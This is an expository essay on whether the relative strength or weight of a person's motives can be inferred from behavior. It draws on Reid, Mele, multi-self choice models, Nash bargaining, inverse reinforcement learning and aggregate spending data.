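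Reid thought the strength of motives could be measured. For appetites and passions, he proposed measuring the effort it takes to resist them. For reasons, he proposed asking which course best serves a person's duty and real happiness. Someone who gets out of bed to help a neighbor acts on the stronger motive by the test of reason, though probably on the weaker one by the test of effort. So on either measure people sometimes act against their strongest motive, and the doctrine that the strongest motive always prevails becomes a substantive but false claim. Reid made an exception for nonhuman animals, which he thought always follow their strongest appetite because they have no self-control.

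Modern philosophers call a version of the old doctrine the "law of desire". Burdman notes that its critics and defenders all rely on judgements about how strong desires are. One version, in Mele's (2013) *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, is that people who act intentionally do, or try to do, what they are most strongly motivated to do at the time. Mele defends this claim only with qualifications, which help to answer Reid.

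In one of Mele's cases, Fred is holding a cookie and wants to eat it right away more than he wants anything else, though he thinks he shouldn't. Because acting takes time, a driver about to turn left can still stop when a dog runs into the road, and Mele argues that Fred can stop in the same way by telling himself to. If he succeeds, refraining becomes what he most wants to do. Mele also accepts that the processes linking desires to actions may be biased, so that a person sometimes acts on a weaker desire instead of a stronger one.

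Neither case would make sense if "strongest" just meant "the one that prevails". Fred's desire for the cookie was the strongest at one moment but produced no action. For Mele, then, strength is a state that exists before the action and usually, though not always, leads to it. Motives can again be compared to weights on a pair of scales, without assuming that they alone determine the result, since Fred's self-control also affects it.

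This removes the circularity in the definition, but it makes strength harder to read from behavior. Sripada argues in *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind* that people have two motivational systems, one deliberative and one emotional. Mele explains that on this account only the deliberative system can use willpower, which can suppress a desire even when that desire remains the stronger of the two. An observer who saw only the resulting behavior would then mistake the weaker desire for the stronger one.

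Another of Mele's examples shows how several motives can support one action. You need to work late on Friday but expect to be tempted by the pub, so on Wednesday you email your friends to say you won't be coming. If you turned up after all, they would tease you. On Friday you work late, partly to finish the work and partly to avoid being teased. Someone who inferred the strength of your drive for achievement from that evening would overestimate it.

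The blog post *Dimensions of Desire* (2008) adds the practical objection that if we weight desires by their eventual effect on behavior, we can't tell what someone desires until we see what they do. And if small changes in the situation would have changed the decision, the desires hardly seem to have existed beforehand in any stable form.

An observer can test for circularity by estimating the weight of a person's achievement drive from Monday to Thursday and using it to predict Friday's behavior. Because the prediction can fail, it is more than the tautology that the strongest motive is the strongest. An estimate of 0.6 in most weeks describes a stable tendency, but if the estimate swings between 0.2 and 0.9, there is no single weight to find. Even a successful prediction doesn't show that the number is a weight in the required sense, because many different models can produce the same prediction.

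### Weight and scale

In a weighted sum, behavior shows only the product of a drive's weight and its utility. Halving achievement's weight and doubling every number in its utility function leaves each option's total unchanged, so the person makes the same choices.

Suppose a person gives 80% of their free time to achievement, and each drive's utility is the square root of its share of the time. The weighted sum is then

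$$w\sqrt{t} + (1-w)\sqrt{1-t}$$

where w is achievement's weight and t is its share. The sum is largest when t/(1 − t) equals the square of w/(1 − w). Here t/(1 − t) is 4, so w/(1 − w) is 2 and achievement's weight is 2/3. If we had doubled all of rest's utilities, the same 80% would have implied a weight of 0.8 for achievement. No further observation of this person could show which figure is right, because they describe the same behavior.

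Scoring every drive from 0 to 1 would settle the matter by convention, but the estimate would then depend on the available options, as the grant-maker Abdullah's verdict did. For example, someone comparing jobs might always value one free evening a week at $2,000 a year. If the jobs differ by up to five evenings and $10,000, the two ranges matter equally, so free time and money each have a weight of 1/2. Adding a job that pays $10,000 more than the highest-paying one doubles the range for money and raises its weight to 2/3, even though the person still trades evenings for money at the same rate.

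Weighted Nash bargaining avoids the problem of units, but it needs a disagreement point, and behavior under a settlement doesn't show what would have happened without one. Suppose the person gives achievement 60% of the time. If both drives start from zero, achievement's weight is 0.6. If rest would have secured 20% of the time anyway and achievement nothing, the rule maximizes

$$t^{w}(0.8-t)^{1-w}$$

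The maximum is at t = 0.8w, so a share of 60% now implies a weight of 0.75.

### One division of time, several rules

The observer also has to know which rule the person's drives follow. Suppose the person divides their time evenly, and each drive's utility is proportional to its time. Under the Nash rule, with gains measured from zero, the even split shows that the weights are equal. The weighted sum also implies equal weights, but only because any other weights would have given all the time to one drive. With equal weights, the sum is the same for every division, so this rule would equally have allowed the person to spend 90% of their time on achievement.

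A 60/40 division makes the differences easier to see.

| How the drives share the time | Achievement's weight if it gets 60% |
| --- | --- |
| Nash bargaining, both drives starting from zero | 0.60 |
| Nash bargaining, rest sure of 20% | 0.75 |
| Weighted sum, utility proportional to time | 0.50 |
| Weighted sum, utility equal to the square root of time | 0.55 |
| A lottery each evening, with chances equal to the weights | About 0.60 |

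Further observations can rule out some of these possibilities. Suppose the person finds a better way to study, so that each hour gives the achievement drive twice as much utility as before. The Nash rule with both drives starting from zero still allots 60% of the person's time to achievement, because doubling a drive's utilities has no effect on it. Under the weighted sum of square roots, t/(1 − t) doubles from 1.5 to 3, so achievement's share rises to 75%. An observer who had estimated the weights beforehand could check which prediction was right.

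Other pairs of rules are harder to separate. A weighted sum in which each drive's utility is the logarithm of its time recommends the same division as the Nash rule in every such case, but the two rules differ on gambles. For example, a coin toss could give the whole week either to achievement or to rest. Under the Nash rule with equal weights, the toss is exactly as good as an even division, a result Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found doubtful for donations. Under the sum of logarithms, it is the worst possible plan because one drive is certain to get nothing. Most people would probably refuse the toss, which is evidence against the Nash rule with utilities proportional to time, though it doesn't establish which rule they follow.

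### Different drives behind the same choices

Even if the observer knows the rule, different sets of drives can produce the same behavior. Suppose one drive takes control on each occasion, with a chance equal to its weight, and picks its favorite from whatever is available. One person has two drives of weight 1/2, which rank four options abcd and badc from best to worst. Another person, whose two equally weighted drives rank them abdc and bacd, chooses each option with the same probability as the first person, whichever options are available.

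These two people choose with the same frequencies from every possible menu. If a and b are both available, each person picks a half the time and b half the time, whatever else is on the menu. If only one of the two is available, they always pick it. If the menu contains only c and d, each picks c half the time and d half the time. The two people differ in whether the drive that prefers a to b also prefers c to d, and no single choice shows this.

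A mixture would also produce the same choices. Someone could have all four drives, with weight x on each of abcd and badc and weight 1/2 − x on each of the other two, for any x from 0 to 1/2. The drive that ranks the options abcd could therefore have any weight up to 1/2, or not exist, without changing the person's choices.

An observer could learn more by recording choices in pairs. If the same drive stays in control all evening, and the observer offers a or b before dinner and c or d afterwards, the first person will always follow a with c, and the second will always follow a with d. But the observer needs some way of knowing that the same drive stayed in control through dinner.

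Logarithmic pooling leaves even more freedom. According to the theorem of Lee and colleagues about dividing an agent into distinct parts, somebody can pick the weights first and then find parts that pool to the distribution they observed. The earlier example of a month's project shows how this works. Achievement preferred an app to an essay by 2 to 1, the wish for money preferred it by 8 to 1, and pooling them at equal weights gave 4 to 1. An observer who sees only the 4 to 1 could instead suppose that achievement has a weight of 2/3 and that the wish for money prefers the app by 16 to 1. The result is the same, because

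$$2^{2/3} \times 16^{1/3} = 4$$

If achievement had a weight of 0.9, the wish for money would need to prefer the app by 2,048 to 1. That preference is extreme, but the pooled behavior gives no reason to reject it.

### When any pattern of choices fits

Another difficulty is that a model may fit any behavior if its weights can vary. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, study a person with many conflicting preferences, each a strict ranking of the options, with weights that add up to 1. An aggregation rule uses the weighted rankings to make a choice from every menu, and it must satisfy three conditions. If a ranking moves the chosen option up without reordering the others, the rule must still choose that option. The rule must treat all options alike, whatever their names. It must also not react abruptly to tiny changes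 in the weights, except where options tie.

Green and Hojman prove that almost every such rule can produce every possible pattern of single choices if the person can hold any ranking with any weight. They conclude that the model "cannot be rejected using choice data alone".

The proof starts by giving every ranking equal weight, so the options in every menu tie. Small changes in the weights then break the ties. With three options there are six rankings, and five of their weights can vary freely because the total is fixed. There are also five ties to break, one in each of the three pairs and two in the menu of all three options. With four options, 23 weights can vary freely and there are 17 ties to break. For almost every rule, adjusting the weights can break all the ties in whatever directions the observed choices require.

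We may learn little about the weights from choices that form a cycle. Suppose someone picks work over a party, the party over a nap, and the nap over work. Three drives could explain this if they rank the options work-party-nap, party-nap-work and nap-work-party, and the option with more combined weight behind it wins each comparison. Two drives then favor each choice. Equal weights would produce the cycle, but so would weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. On this explanation, we can infer from the choices only that each drive has less than half the total weight.

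Ambrus and Rozen's earlier result, that a model with enough selves can fit whatever a person does, is the counterpart for numerical utilities. Even a limit on the number of selves may exclude very little. In *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2008) count the "mistakes" in a person's choices, meaning departures from ordinary consistency. Under an assumption about scale, they find that a model generally needs at most five "reasons", or utility functions, for each mistake. About ten selves would thus be enough to explain a person who made two mistakes. A psychologist who allowed a dozen selves could fit that person's choices, though a limit of two might rule them out.

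### Limiting the model to two motives

The most direct remedy is to assume few drives. Many theories of behavior use only two, such as self-interest and concern for others. Green and Hojman show that with three options, a model with two rankings can explain choices that look like those of a single preference, as well as a tendency to pick the compromise when all three are available. It can't explain cycles, or someone who, given all three options, picks the one that loses both pairwise comparisons.

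In a choice between two options, the heavier drive always determines the choice, so choices from pairs follow its ranking and can't form a cycle. When all three options are available, the option the heavier drive ranks first has more weight behind it at every level of the ranking than the one it ranks last, so the last-ranked option can't win.

Green and Hojman's example is a person who divides a dollar with someone else. They can keep all of it, keep 75 cents, or split it evenly. The selfish drive ranks larger amounts higher, and the drive for fairness ranks the options in the opposite order. The person keeps the larger amount when only two of these options are available, but keeps 75 cents when all three are.

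Suppose each drive gives an option 1 point for first place, 0.7 for second and 0 for last, multiplied by the drive's weight. Keeping 75 cents then scores 0.7, because both drives rank it second. Keeping everything scores w, the selfish drive's weight. The choices from pairs show that w is more than 1/2, and choosing the compromise shows that w is less than 0.7. If second place were worth 0.6, the upper limit would be 0.6.

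So a two-motive model can be falsified, and it gives a range for the weight. Other restrictions have a similar effect. For example, if every ranking agrees that more fuel economy and more safety are better, the model can't explain someone who picks a car that is worse than another in both respects and otherwise identical. But these restrictions are assumptions about the person's drives, and the choices alone rarely justify them. Someone could satisfy the two-motive test and still have a dozen drives whose combined effect happens to look like that of two.

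### Physiology, hunger and praise

Physiology might provide independent evidence about what the drives are. If separate brain systems handle hunger and threat, a researcher could study each system's preferences before looking at how the animal resolves a conflict between them.

Separate evidence of how strongly each drive favors an option would help a great deal. In the example of the app, suppose such evidence showed that achievement favored the app by 2 to 1 and the wish for money favored it by 8 to 1. If those are the only two drives, a combined preference of 4 to 1 is possible only with equal weights.

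But the researcher must have found all the drives, because knowing some of them perfectly doesn't determine their weights if others may also affect the behavior. Lee and colleagues also prove that if an agent has two or more unknown parts, then any weights chosen in advance can fit the observed behavior, given suitable preferences for the unknown parts, as long as one known part and one unknown part have positive weight. Achievement could have a weight of 0.6 and the wish for money 0.2, provided that two unnoticed drives of weight 0.1 each had strong enough preferences for the app. Measured in doublings, the known drives contribute 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 of the 2 doublings in a 4 to 1 preference. The unnoticed drives must supply the remaining 0.8, so their preferences for the app must add up to 8 doublings.

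An experimenter could also change one drive. Suppose a well-fed animal crosses open ground for food only if there are at least 4 grams of it, but after a day without food, it crosses for 1 gram. If its fear of open ground hasn't changed and the value of food is proportional to its amount, each gram now has four times the effect on its choice. In a weighted sum, this could be because the hunger drive has more weight or because each gram has more utility for that drive, and the experimenter can't tell which from the animal's behavior. If the two drives started with equal weights, the weights could now be 0.8 for hunger and 0.2 for fear, or they could still be equal.

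The choice between the two interpretations matters if the measured weights will be used in a Nash bargain. Quadrupling hunger's utilities would not affect the bargain, but raising its weight to 0.8 could affect it a lot. The experiment shows the size of the change in hunger, but not whether that change belongs in the utilities or the weight.

Changing one drive at a time is more useful for telling which names on a list refer to the same drive. Suppose a person wins an award and hears only praise for a month. If they lose interest in public talks but pursue promotion as keenly as before, career and recognition are probably different drives. If their interest in both falls by the same amount, that is some evidence for one drive with two names. But praise is a much less precise treatment than withholding food, and it may also change what the person expects from a promotion.

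### Fitting weights and predicting new choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring goals from actions. The researcher lists the rewards that an animal or machine might be pursuing and assumes that it usually, though not always, picks the action with the larger weighted total. A common formula is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,(w_1 Q_1(a) + w_2 Q_2(a))}}{\sum_b e^{\beta\,(w_1 Q_1(b) + w_2 Q_2(b))}}$$

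where P(a) is the probability of action a, Q₁ and Q₂ are the returns that each drive expects from an action, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and β expresses how consistently the animal follows the totals. The researcher looks for the weights under which the recorded actions are most probable.

Suppose an animal chooses between two paths. When one path has an extra unit of food and no extra danger, the animal takes it 95% of the time. When that path also has an extra unit of danger, the animal takes it 90% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds is about 2.94 with food alone, which is the effect of food, and about 2.20 with food and danger. The difference, about 0.75, is the effect of danger. If the two effects are rescaled to add up to 1, hunger has a weight of about 0.80 and fear about 0.20.

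The precision of these figures is misleading because they depend on the researcher's choice of units. Halving the unit of danger would halve the effect per unit and make hunger's weight about 0.89. The method estimates a rate of exchange between food and danger, which yields weights only after someone has chosen the units.

Researchers can guard well against excessive flexibility by testing a model on choices they set aside before fitting it. A model with a dozen drives may fit last month's choices by treating every accident as a preference, and it will then predict next month's choices badly. The same test can expose a wrong rule, as in the example of the better way to study. But it can't distinguish between two models that always make the same predictions. Changing the units of danger, or giving one drive two names and dividing its weight between them, leaves every predicted choice the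 same.

### What divided spending can reveal

Behavior does determine the weights in at least one case. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, ask what an economist can learn about individual consumers from their combined spending. They assume that a consumer whose budget doubles buys twice as much of everything. They then combine consumers by averaging the logarithms of their expenditure functions, weighting each consumer by their share of total income. An expenditure function gives the cost of reaching a fixed level of satisfaction at each set of prices.

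Different populations of consumers can usually produce the same total spending. But if there are only two goods and each consumer will always exchange one for the other at a fixed rate, one can infer both the consumers' preferences and their incomes from the total spending.

The result applies to one person if each drive controls a share of their spending money. Suppose achievement controls 60% and values an evening class at three massages, while rest controls 40% and values a class at half a massage. If a class costs less than half a massage, both drives spend their whole share on classes. If it costs between half a massage and three massages, only achievement buys classes, so classes get 60% of the money. If it costs more than three massages, neither drive buys classes.

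An observer who varies the price therefore sees spending on classes fall in two steps. The fall of 40 percentage points is rest's weight, and the fall of 60 is achievement's. Nobody has to compare the drives' utilities, because each drive compares only its own options. The division of money also matches the Nash rule if each drive's satisfaction is proportional to what it spends and both start from zero.

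If the career and recognition drives both value a class at three massages, their spending falls at the same price. The observer sees a single drop of 60 percentage points, whether the drives control 30% each or 50% and 10%. If recognition values a class at only two massages, there are two drops, and the observer can read off the separate weights.

The method still depends on what the observer assumes about the drives. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that, with two goods, a mixture of consumers with fixed exchange rates can reproduce any single preference that treats the goods as substitutes. If spending on classes falls smoothly as the price rises, the person might have a great many drives or one drive with a more complicated preference. The method also assumes that each purchase serves only the drive that paid for it, which would be false of a class that is both useful and relaxing.

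### Why the total can be enough

The spending example suggests a partial answer to the circularity problem. Choices can't reveal the separate weights of identical drives, but a rule that gives the same result when a drive is split into identical copies doesn't require those weights.

Suppose career and recognition have identical preferences and weights w₁ and w₂, and the person's behavior follows such a rule. Replacing them with one drive that has the same preferences and weight w₁ + w₂ would not change the person's behavior. The probability of any record of choices therefore depends only on the sum, so no record can be evidence for weights of 0.3 and 0.3 over 0.5 and 0.1. Recommendations made with that rule also depend only on the sum, so the observer doesn't need to know how it is divided.

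An observer who fits the weights from behavior gets the same total for achievement whether the list of drives names it once or twice. Counting would double achievement's share of the tally when it is named twice, so the result would depend on how somebody wrote the list.

The fitting procedure must also keep a drive's total weight from depending on how many names the drive has, and common procedures may not. Researchers often add a penalty for large weights to stop a model from fitting chance patterns. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, a single achievement drive of weight 0.6 adds 0.36 to the penalty, while two copies of weight 0.3 add only 0.18 together. The procedure then tends to give achievement a larger total weight when it has two names. If the penalty is the plain sum of the weights, achievement adds 0.6 either way.

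The argument also depends on how drives produce behavior. If the highest single bid wins, rest can beat two copies of achievement even when their combined bid is higher. An observer would then conclude that achievement is weaker than rest, because the person's behavior reflects the size of a drive's largest copy rather than the total across its copies.

The total is a definite number only after somebody has fixed the units or the disagreement point and identified the rule. Someone who uses the weighted sum for both measurement and advice can keep the same units throughout, so the arbitrary choice cancels out, but the advice will mostly be to do what the person already does. Someone who measures with the sum and advises with the Nash rule will give different advice, which will depend on the units they chose.

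Drives that have agreed so far may disagree later. Suppose achievement, which consists of career and recognition, has a total weight of 0.6, and the person must choose between a well-paid job in obscurity and a badly paid one in public view. Career favors the first job, recognition favors the second, and rest favors neither. Under a weighted sum with career and recognition on the same scale, the person should take the well-paid job if career's weight is more than 0.3. Past choices in which career and recognition always agreed are compatible with any weight for career from 0 to 0.6.

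Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, deal with a similar gap by reporting a range. Their method finds every set of conflicting preferences that could explain a person's choices, then calculates the most and the least that a change could benefit the person. The same approach works here. If the person once gave up a public role for a raise of similar importance, that choice raises the lower bound on career's weight to 0.3, so the weight lies between 0.3 and 0.6. That range is enough to recommend the well-paid job, or at least to rank it no lower than the other, without finding career's exact weight.
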